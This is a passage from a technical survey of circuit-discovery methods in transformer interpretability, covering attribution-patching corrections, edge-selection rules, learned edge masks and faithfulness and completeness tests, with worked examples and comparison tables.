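EAP-IG's advantage probably comes from the few edges at the top of the ranking. Its scores correlated with exact effects at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's ranking agreed with exact patching better than EAP's did only among roughly the top 50 edges. EAP-IG also did better wherever the two methods differed in tests on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, which used 100 examples per task. EAP's total failure on subject-verb agreement did not recur in these larger models, although the tests left out the smallest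 circuits.

### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Attention has its own version of saturation. A head turns attention scores $a_j$ into weights $A_j$ with the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. If $g_j$ is the slope of the output with respect to the weight on position $j$, the slope with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k) .$$

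This gradient is close to zero when almost all the weight is already on position $j$, because every other $A_k$ is then tiny. Suppose a head has two positions to attend to, with scores of 10 and 0. The weight on the first is 0.99995. If the corrupted prompt lowers the first score to 0, that weight falls to 0.5, a change of about −0.5. The gradient gives an estimate of only −0.00045.

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, avoids this by recomputing the softmax. It puts the corrupted query or key into the head, works out the new weights $A'_k$ exactly, and uses the gradient only from that point on:

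$$\sum_k (A'_k - A_k)\, g_k .$$

In the example, this gives the right change in the weight. Recomputing the softmax takes little computation because the rest of the network doesn't have to run again.

AtP\* also deals with cancellation. A component may raise the output directly and lower it through a later layer. Suppose the true effects are 1.0 and −0.6, for a total of 0.4, but the gradient overestimates the indirect effect as −1.0. The estimates then add up to zero, and a component that matters disappears from the ranking. A step called GradDrop repeats the backward pass with the gradient through one layer blocked each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

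$$\text{average over layers } \ell \text{ of } \left|\, s^{(\text{layer } \ell \text{ blocked})} \right| .$$

Blocking the later layer in the example leaves 1.0, so the component reappears. This takes one extra backward pass per layer, or twelve in GPT-2 small. It also loses the sign of the effect, so it is better for finding candidates than for determining what they do.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* tested its own version of AtP\* on Pythia-410M. Estimation error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for MLP neurons, which makes sense for a correction to attention. These figures may not be a fair test of AtP\*, because the paper describes GradDrop as suppressing gradients where a component's activation changes region, rather than blocking one layer at a time, and counts no extra compute for it.

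### Attention self-repair

The softmax slope also vanishes when the head divides its attention among positions that carry the same information, because $g_j - g_k$ is then zero. If one score drops, the softmax moves the weight to the others, which supply the same value. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

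If a head attends to three positions with scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, its output is 0.991. Lowering either of the first two scores to 0 reduces the output by only 0.009, but lowering both reduces it by 0.324. The recomputed softmax in AtP\* doesn't help, because it correctly computes the effect of changing one score at a time, and that effect is close to zero. Edin and colleagues found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases of self-repair per input, depending on the model and dataset.

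Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), uses the EAP formula but changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the attention weights with the scores divided by a temperature of 2. This spreads the weight to positions with different values, so the slopes no longer cancel. In the example, the product $A_1 A_3$ that determines the slope rises from 0.0045 to 0.030.
- It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Otherwise removing one component lets the others grow to fill the gap, which hides its effect.
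- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals that come from the same source.

Edin and colleagues illustrate the halving with a query of $4X$ and a key of $5X$, whose product is $20X^2$. At $X = 3$ the product is 180, so replacing $X$ with zero changes it by 180. The gradient estimate is 360, because it counts $X$ once through the query and once through the key. Halving corrects this, but only when the replacement value is zero. If the corrupted value is 2, the true change is 100, the ordinary gradient estimate is 120, and halving gives 60. Since corrupted values are often close to clean ones, the correction could make some edge scores less accurate.

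GIM takes about as much compute as EAP. On the circuit benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, it had the highest CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve, in ten of eleven combinations of model and task. Its CPR averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. On CMD, which penalises any departure from the full model, it was only about as good as EAP-IG.

It is less clear that fixing self-repair produced these gains. Edin and colleagues tested the method without each change, but only for scoring input tokens, which takes less computation than evaluating circuits. On yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2-2B, the full method scored 0.59 for finding tokens that matter. The score fell to 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without the normalisation change, and 0.09 without the halving. The temperature change also made little difference in most other tests. The halving may work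 well for input tokens because the replacement was the vector for a blank space, which is probably much further from the original token than a typical corrupted prompt is from a clean one.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) goes further and removes the nonlinear parts of the network from the backward pass. Jafari and colleagues published it in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time. Its score for an edge looks almost the same as EAP's:

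$$s_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \left.\frac{\partial \tilde{M}}{\partial h_v}\right|_{\text{clean}} .$$

$\tilde{M}$ is the output of a simplified network that matches the original on the clean prompt. This network fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their clean values. For an activation function of the form $x\,\sigma(x)$, it also fixes $\sigma(x)$, so the function becomes multiplication by a constant. Like GIM, RelP halves the gradient at products inside MLPs. These rules make the scores at each layer add up to the same total, so no part of the output is counted twice.

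RelP needs only one backward pass. Arora and colleagues tested it on single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, using subject-verb agreement. With about 200 neurons it reached near-perfect faithfulness, and in almost every setting it beat integrated gradients, which used ten backward passes. The result for edges is weaker. On the circuit benchmark with the same model, RelP's average CMD (zero is best) was 0.08, the same as plain EAP's, while EAP-IG's was 0.10. RelP did better than EAP on the harder science questions (0.15 against 0.18) and worse on the easier ones (0.15 against 0.11).

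Fixing the attention weights stops gradients from reaching a head's queries and keys, so every edge into them scores zero, even if the circuit depends on it. On the indirect-object task, for example, the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers through such edges. Arora and colleagues reported the best of several variants on the benchmark, and that variant may treat attention differently.

RelP and GIM both change how the gradient propagates back through the network, but they still compute it on the clean prompt. Neither can recover the edge in the first saturation example. They also don't work with KL divergence, because its gradient at the output is zero on the clean prompt and stays zero however it is propagated back.

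### Second-order correction

EAP drops everything in the Taylor series after the first term. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) puts the next term back. If patching changes a component's activation by $d$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = d^\top \nabla M + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d ,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to that activation. The full matrix would be enormous, but the product $Hd$ takes only one further backward pass.

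In the two-layer network from the path-patching section, EAP scored the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ at −12, but the exact effect was −8. Since $f_1$ squares its input, its second derivative is 2, and the correction is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times (-2)^2 = 4$. Adding this to −12 gives exactly −8. The correction also fixes the other two edges that EAP overestimated, because this network has no terms above the second order.

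The paper attributes most of the error to the rest of the network's response to the patch, not to the nonlinearity of the patched component itself. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting neurons with their own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

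The size of the second term also works as a warning sign. The paper divides it by the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|d^\top H d|}{2\,|d^\top \nabla M|} .$$

A value near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged were that far off. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, the previous-token head that attribution patching had underestimated, had a value of 1.32. The correction moved it from 27th place to 12th.

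When the patch is large, a single correction can overshoot. The multi-step version splits the patch into $K$ smaller ones and adds up the corrected estimates:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{K}\, d^\top \nabla M(a_{k-1}) + \frac{1}{2K^2}\, d^\top H(a_{k-1})\, d\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,d ,$$

where $a$ is the clean activation. The remaining error shrinks with the square of $K$ as long as the response is smooth. The next table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

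| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |

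Five steps reduced the error in every case here, but by very different amounts. On the indirect-object task the error nearly disappeared in two models, while on factual recall it stayed above 40%. One step made Pythia-410M's estimates much worse.

The correction's running time depends on the version. The paper reports that the correction takes about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching, using one product $Hd$ for all components together. But that product also includes interactions between components, which the formula for a single component leaves out. Isolating each component's curvature takes a separate backward pass per component, while exact patching measures each component's effect with a single forward pass. The isolated version, which the paper used for its edge scores on the circuit benchmark, therefore probably saves no time over exact patching.

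This correction could in principle handle KL divergence, because the term it adds is the leading term of the divergence. The paper's tests covered logits, probabilities and cross-entropy, but not KL.

### Accurate estimates and good circuits

GIM's errors in the last table are higher than those of uncorrected attribution patching in five of the six rows, yet GIM does very well at finding circuits. The next table shows CPR in the six settings where both papers report it. The last column comes from *When Attribution Patching Lies* and the others from Edin and colleagues. The two papers' baseline scores differ somewhat.

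| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | GIM | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 | 1.76 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 | 1.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.29 | 3.20 | 3.54 | 2.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | 1.64 | 2.52 | 1.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.08 | 1.53 | 2.36 | 1.94 |

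GIM equals or beats the second-order method in every row, but the two methods estimate different things. The second-order method estimates the effect of each component alone, while GIM is meant to account for several changing at once, as they do when researchers test a circuit. CPR also gives higher scores to circuits that do the task more strongly than the full model. On CMD, the five-step method beat both EAP and EAP-IG in five of the six settings. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the indirect-object task, where plain EAP did best.

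The choice of correction can change the circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models and compared the heads and MLPs that each method selected. For the same task, only 23% of the components found by either method were found by both. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. Anyone drawing conclusions from a circuit's components should therefore check whether those components also appear with a different correction.

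## From edge scores to a circuit: selection rules and learned masks

EAP and its corrections give every edge a score, but the edges chosen for a circuit have to form working routes from the input to the output, and picking the highest scores doesn't guarantee this. Better selection rules fix part of the problem. Learned masks instead train the whole selection at once, without scoring each edge separately first.

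### How a top-scoring edge can be useless

Syed and colleagues used the simplest rule, which keeps the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores. Suppose a network has two components, A and B, that work in parallel, and four edges:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.9 |
| A to output | 0.3 |
| Input to B | 0.5 |
| B to output | 0.6 |

With $n = 2$, the rule keeps the edge from the input to A and the edge from B to the output, but neither has any effect. The edge into A has the highest score in the network, but the rule drops the edge that carries A's output onward because that edge has the lowest score. B receives only corrupted signals, so it outputs exactly what it would on the corrupted prompt.

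Hanna and colleagues therefore remove every node that has no incoming edges or no outgoing edges. They repeat this until no such nodes remain, because removing one node can remove another's last incoming or outgoing edge. In the example, this leaves an empty circuit.

They also replaced the simple rule with a greedy search that grows the circuit from the output:

1. Start with only the output node.
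2. List every unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the largest absolute score, along with its sender.
4. Repeat until the circuit has $n$ edges.

In the example, the search first adds the edge from B to the output and then the edge from the input to B, which makes a working route. Every node added this way has an outgoing edge but may have no incoming one. EAP's small circuits for subject-verb agreement ended up empty for this reason. Growing the circuit from the input could instead leave nodes without outgoing edges.

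Hanna and colleagues found that the greedy search gave more faithful circuits than the simple rule, but the search doesn't always find the best set of edges. The route through A has a total score of 1.2 and the route through B has 1.1, but the search never reaches the 0.9 edge because it would have to add the 0.3 edge first. Hanna and colleagues think finding the exact best subgraph is probably NP-hard, which would mean no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large graphs.

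### Keeping or dropping negative edges

EAP scores are negative for edges that help the model answer correctly. Papers on edge selection usually flip the sign, so in this section a positive score means that the edge helps.

Ranking by signed score keeps only the helpful edges, those that raise the logit difference. If these add 4 and the harmful edges subtract 1, the full model has a logit difference of 3, but a circuit of only helpful edges reaches 4. ACDC had the same problem when it was set up to keep the logit difference high. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute score to keep components such as the negative name movers, which are a significant part of what GPT-2 small does on the indirect-object task.

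Mueller and colleagues argue that both choices are valid because they serve different goals. Researchers can drop the negative edges if they only want to know which components support a behaviour, but they have to keep them to explain the model's whole algorithm. The benchmark's CPR score suits the first goal, and its CMD score suits the second.

### Sign filtering, positive shares and integer programming

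*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) uses EAP-IG scores unchanged and tries to improve only how edges are selected. Its first change deals with edges whose scores have an unreliable sign. Across ten samples of the data, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task had both positive and negative scores, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

To filter these out, they drew $\tau = 10$ resamples of the dataset with replacement, scored every edge on each, and computed the interval

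$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}},$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of edge $e$'s ten scores. An edge stays only if its whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on one side of zero. This filter is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation across resamples already estimates the uncertainty in the score, so dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about a third of its proper width. Even so, the filter raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task on validation data, though it made CMD worse in four of them.

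The second change is to fill a fixed share of the circuit with the edges with the highest positive scores, then choose the rest by absolute score. This is meant to reduce the risk that ranking by absolute score alone will fill a small circuit with harmful edges. The best share varies by model and task, so researchers have to tune it each time.

The third change replaces greedy search with an integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the variables are whole numbers. Let $x_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, and let $y_v$ do the same for node $v$. With $a(e)$ as the edge's score, the program is

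$$\max \sum_e a(e)\,x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k, \quad x_{u \to v} \le \min(y_u, y_v), \quad \sum_{v} x_{u \to v} \ge y_u, \quad \sum_{u} x_{u \to v} \ge y_v .$$

The constraints limit the circuit to $k$ edges and require it to include both ends of every chosen edge. Every chosen node except the output must have a chosen outgoing edge, and every chosen node except the input must have a chosen incoming edge. Because the graph has no loops, these constraints ensure that every chosen edge lies on a route from input to output. In the four-edge example with $k = 2$, the program finds the route through A that greedy search missed.

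Another constraint can set a minimum number of positive edges, but its published results are odd. Minimum shares of 60% to 90% gave the same scores as no minimum, while minimums of 30% to 50% often gave different scores. A looser minimum can't rule out a circuit that a stricter one allows, so the code may have departed from the formula, for example by dropping the constraint when no circuit could satisfy it.

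The integer program found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but this made little difference to faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores themselves are the weak point. This seems right, since finding the highest total helps only if the total predicts how the circuit will behave. Integer programming also scales poorly with the number of edges, so it is hard to justify for large models.

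### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues skip the scores and search directly for a subgraph that behaves like the model. If $G$ is the full graph and $C$ the circuit, their goal is

$$\min_C\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(P_G \,\|\, P_C)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \ge c ,$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence and $c$ is the proportion of edges to remove. There are far too many subgraphs to try, so Edge Pruning gives each edge a gate $g_{u \to v}$ between 0 and 1. The input to component $v$ becomes

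$$h_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \big[\, g_{u \to v}\, z_u + (1 - g_{u \to v})\, z'_u \,\big],$$

where $u$ also ranges over the initial token vectors, $z_u$ is the sender's output in the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. An open gate ($g = 1$) passes on the sender's current output, and a closed gate ($g = 0$) passes on the corrupted one. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts all the gates together.

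An ordinary transformer can't compute this formula because it stores only the running sum of component outputs, which is the same for every component that reads it. Once the edges have gates, each receiver needs its own weighted sum. To compute these sums, Bhaskar and colleagues store every component's output separately, in what they call a disentangled residual stream, which takes much more memory.

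Gates could also settle at values such as 0.4, which would make the final circuit ambiguous. To discourage this, the method adds random noise to each gate during training, stretches the result from [0, 1] to [−0.1, 1.1], and clips it back to [0, 1]. This hard-concrete distribution often gives exactly 0 or 1, but gradient descent can still adjust it. After training, a threshold sets each gate to 0 or 1.

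The training loss is

$$D(P_G \,\|\, P_C) + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2 ,$$

where $s$ is the current proportion of closed gates and $t$ is a target that rises during training. The method raises the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ when the circuit lags behind the target. Edge gates alone had trouble removing enough edges, so each sender also has a gate that can close all its outgoing edges at once.

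Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small, using separate prompts for training and testing. Edge Pruning did about as well as the other two on gendered pronouns and a single-template version of the indirect-object task, but clearly better on Greater-Than and a 30-template version of the indirect-object task. On the 30-template version, it matched ACDC's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model on that version with 96.6% of edges removed, and the running time in seconds.

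| Training prompts | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.92 (18,783 s) | 3.47 (21 s) | 0.25 (2,756 s) |
| 400 | 0.88 (40,759 s) | 3.66 (43 s) | 0.22 (2,931 s) |
| 100,000 | not run | 3.78 (12,260 s) | 0.20 (3,042 s) |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so at this size the circuits from ACDC and EAP are worse than random choice. Edge Pruning's running time barely grows because it always runs for 3,000 training steps.

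The comparison probably makes gradient scores look weaker than they are, because it uses plain EAP rather than EAP-IG and keeps the top-scoring edges rather than using greedy search. Gu and colleagues removed about 94% of edges and found a much smaller gap between EAP and Edge Pruning.

### Boolean expressions in CodeLlama-13B

Edge Pruning also works on CodeLlama-13B, which has over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Bhaskar and colleagues used it to study how the model evaluates expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". To test whether the model uses the same mechanism when it gets an instruction as when it gets three solved examples, they found one circuit for each kind of prompt.

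| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the model's edges, and its accuracy on the prompts used to find it is within three percentage points of the full model's. The two circuits share 653 edges, while two random circuits of the same sizes would share less than one on average. The shared edges alone achieve much higher accuracy than the 50% expected from guessing. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that one mechanism explains a large part of the behaviour in both settings, although each circuit loses accuracy on the other kind of prompt.

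The circuits match the model less closely than their accuracy suggests. The instruction circuit gives the same answer as the full model on only 90% of prompts, so it gets some prompts right that the model gets wrong. The circuits are also hard to understand. Bhaskar and colleagues examined two connected heads, one attending from "and" or "or" to the token before it and the other from an operand back to the operator. They suggest that the pair computes the value of the expression, but they didn't test this. Each run took 32 H100 GPUs about 35 hours, so few researchers could repeat the experiment.

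### Uniform Gradient Sampling

Li and Janson train gates too, but they treat each one as a probability $\theta$ that the edge belongs in the circuit. On each training example, Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) sets the gate $\alpha$ at random:

- With probability $w = \theta(1 - \theta)$, $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1.
- With probability $\theta - w/2$, $\alpha = 1$ and the edge is fully open.
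- With probability $1 - \theta - w/2$, $\alpha = 0$ and the edge is fully closed.

For an undecided edge with $\theta = 0.5$, the gate is partly open 25% of the time. At $\theta = 0.9$ this falls to 9%, so most of the measurements are of edges whose membership in the circuit is still uncertain.

UGS updates $\theta$ using the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $\alpha$, averaged over the examples where the gate was partly open. The uniform distribution matters because

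$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha = L(1) - L(0) .$$

The average gradient therefore equals the full effect of opening the edge when the other gates are fixed. UGS measures many edges at once, so the equality is only approximate, but the error should be small if few gates are partly open at the same time.

On the indirect-object task, UGS found a 385-edge circuit in GPT-2 small with a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges. UGS also beat Li and Janson's own version of hard-concrete training, in which many gates had not converged after 10,000 batches. Edge Pruning did no better than that version in their tests. A UGS run takes one to two hours on an A100, about as long as ACDC.

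### What joint training adds

In the OR gate from the ACDC section, either of two heads is enough, so patching each edge alone gives both heads' edges a score of zero, and a selection rule may drop both. Training the mask's gates together helps in cases like this.

Suppose instead that UGS leaves the second head's edge open half the time. Closing the first head's edge has no effect when the second is open, but takes the gate's output from 1 to 0 when the second is closed. The average effect is 0.5, which pushes training toward keeping the first edge. ACDC also tests edges with others already removed, but it never reverses a removal, whereas UGS can reopen an edge during training.

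Joint training still doesn't find both heads. As the second edge's probability approaches 1, the first edge's effect approaches zero and the sparsity penalty removes it. This leaves a working circuit with one of the two heads, and which one remains may depend on chance. Something similar seems to happen in real models. Bhaskar and colleagues trained gates from 12 random seeds on each of three tasks and got almost equally faithful circuits each time, but any two circuits for the same task shared only about 40% to 70% of their edges.

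### Could training build a circuit the model does not use?

A method that adjusts thousands of gates to match an output might find a circuit that gives the right answers but that the intact model doesn't use. This is a real concern because subnetwork probing, an earlier mask method, had some success even on networks with shuffled weights.

Li and Janson compared trained circuits with random ones of similar size. With corrupted-input values on the excluded edges, random circuits had an average KL divergence of 4.26 on the indirect-object task, compared with 0.19 for the UGS circuit. On Greater-Than the figures were 1.79 and 0.02. Most small subgraphs therefore can't do these tasks. But a few random draws can't show whether training, which searches a huge number of subgraphs, could find one that does the task in a way the full model doesn't. A better test would be to train the gates on a network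 with shuffled weights.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They removed each circuit edge once from the full model and once from the circuit, and measured the change in KL divergence each time. The two effects were almost proportional, and every edge that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit. Some edges had a small but noticeable effect in the circuit and none in the model, perhaps because the full model has backups for them that the circuit lacks. The test covers only edges inside the circuit, so it can't reveal important ones that training left out.

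The objection therefore doesn't seem to apply to the strongest edges in a learned circuit, though it may apply to some weaker ones. Bhaskar and colleagues accept that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the model computes its answer, and they advise checking any finding on the full model.

### Combining methods

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined scores and masks in three ways, reasoning that different methods favour different components. The simplest was to average each edge's scores from EAP and from the input-blending and activation-blending versions of EAP-IG. Averaging worked better than taking the highest score, which resembles taking the union of the methods' circuits, or the lowest, which resembles taking their intersection.

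Their second ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as a starting point for Edge Pruning. It ranks the edges in each layer by absolute score, converts the ranks into probabilities of keeping each edge, and sets the initial gates to match. The gates then need only 1,000 training steps, compared with 3,000 in Bhaskar and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments. Trained gates show how much an edge matters but not whether it helps or hurts, so the method takes the sign from either the original EAP-IG score or the gradient at the gate.

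The third ensemble averages the three sets of gradient-based scores and the trained gates. It had the best CPR of the three ensembles, but its CMD was only about as good as that of EAP-IG alone. Mondorf and colleagues weight the four methods equally, but gates and EAP scores are on different scales, even after the gates' signs are restored. Gates can be as large as 1, while most EAP scores on the indirect-object task are far smaller, so the gates may dominate the average in some settings. Arad and colleagues, who ran the competition, still consider ensembles a promising and accessible direction for circuit discovery.

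## Testing a circuit: faithfulness, known answers and benchmarks

Different methods often return different circuits for the same task. Researchers compare them mainly by faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task when every edge outside the circuit is ablated. A faithful circuit can still lack parts that the model uses or include parts that it doesn't need, so completeness and minimality require separate tests.

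### Normalised faithfulness

Because tasks use different output measures, Hanna and colleagues put the results on a common scale:

$$f = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'} .$$

Here $m$ is the circuit's average score on the task measure, $b$ is the full model's score on the clean prompts, and $b'$ is its score on the corrupted ones. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.00 therefore has a faithfulness of

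$$\frac{3.00 - 0.03}{3.80 - 0.03} = 0.79 .$$

Scores can also fall below 0, the model's level on corrupted prompts, or above 1, the full model's level.

The zero point of the faithfulness score depends on the corrupted prompts, so the same score can mean very different things on different tasks. The last column below gives the faithfulness of a circuit whose task measure is zero, meaning it favours neither right nor wrong answers on average.

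| Task | Full model, clean | Full model, corrupted | Faithfulness of a circuit with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Hypernymy | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| Greater-Than | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.36 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| Capital and country | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 |
| Gender bias | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 |

The gender-bias task is the extreme case. Its corrupted prompts replace a word like "nurse" with "man", which makes GPT-2 small strongly prefer "he", so a score of 0 corresponds to a logit difference far below zero. A circuit with no gender bias scores 0.79. To reach the 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues aimed for, a circuit needs a logit difference of only 0.27, less than a third of the full model's. On the indirect-object task, the same target requires 3.23 out of 3.80. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without the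 raw measure.

The score also depends on what replaces the excluded edges, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of methods. Computing faithfulness can also be slow. For GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, it took Hanna and colleagues longer than finding the circuits.

### Completeness and minimality

A complete circuit includes everything the model uses for the task, including components that lower the score of the right answer. A faithful circuit isn't necessarily complete. In the OR gate from the ACDC section, a circuit with only one of the two heads is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism.

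Arora and colleagues test completeness by ablating the circuit and running what is left:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $M$ is the full model, $\bar C$ is everything outside the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The best score is 0, which means that the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit. In the OR gate, the omitted head does the task alone, so the one-head circuit scores 1, the same as an empty circuit.

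Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, can detect subtler gaps because it tries many different removals. Hanna and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of compute and that nobody knows which removals to try. They couldn't show that their own circuits were complete. They also argue convincingly that completeness matters, because many circuits may reach a given faithfulness but few should be both faithful and complete.

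A minimal circuit has no unnecessary edges. Without this requirement, the full model would count as a perfect circuit. But minimality can conflict with completeness when a model has backups. If a circuit includes both heads of the OR gate, removing either one changes nothing, so both would appear unnecessary in a test that removes one edge at a time.

### Why overlap with a human-found circuit is a weak test

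Early comparisons of ACDC and EAP measured how many edges each method's circuit shared with a circuit researchers had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the known indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%.

Overlap counts all components equally, but one missing edge can stop a circuit from working. On subject-verb agreement, at about 250 edges and above, EAP's circuits overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did. Yet at 250 edges, EAP's circuit was much less faithful than EAP-IG's, probably because it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP. The known indirect-object circuit includes no MLPs, so overlap with it can't show whether a circuit is missing an important one.

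Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two tasks share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The circuits for hypernymy and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58 (the proportion of nodes in either circuit that were in both). The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness ($r = 0.86$). But faithfulness is easy to predict for pairs with almost no overlap or almost complete overlap, and overlap was least informative for the pairs in between.

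Human-found circuits are also unreliable answer keys. The human-found Docstring edges, for example, can't do the task when run alone.

### Models with a known circuit

One way around this problem is to build a model around a circuit chosen in advance. Tracr, which was used to make two of ACDC's test models, does this by compiling programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention heads and MLPs. But compiled weights are very different from trained ones, so a method that works on compiled models may not work on trained ones, as ACDC's results with zero ablation showed.

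InterpBench trains transformers to implement known programs instead of compiling the programs into weights. It assigns each step of a program to particular components, then trains the transformer while swapping activations between inputs. The training rewards the network when a swap changes its output in the same way as the corresponding change to the program, and penalises influence from components outside the circuit. Because the weights come from gradient descent, they are more realistic than compiled ones, and the right answer is still known. However, the penalty probably makes these circuits cleaner than natural ones, since it discourages the backup components that make GPT-2 small hard to analyse.

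### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria for an ideal circuit into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model each get a score on every prompt. If they are equivalent, the circuit should score higher on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of ten percentage points either way.
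- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change in the score. Repeating this up to 10,000 times showed how much irrelevant edges typically matter. Removing a real circuit edge should change the score more than removing at least 90% of the random ones.

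They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and to four that people had found in trained transformers.

| Test | Both Tracr circuits | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Both GPT-2 small circuits failed everything. The induction and Docstring circuits, which did better, come from much smaller models.

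Failing the equivalence test doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit behaves very differently from the model, because the test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 above the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 points too high on half the prompts and 3 points too low on the rest passes. Passing is also weak evidence, because the null hypothesis in all three tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a small dataset makes them easier to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation.

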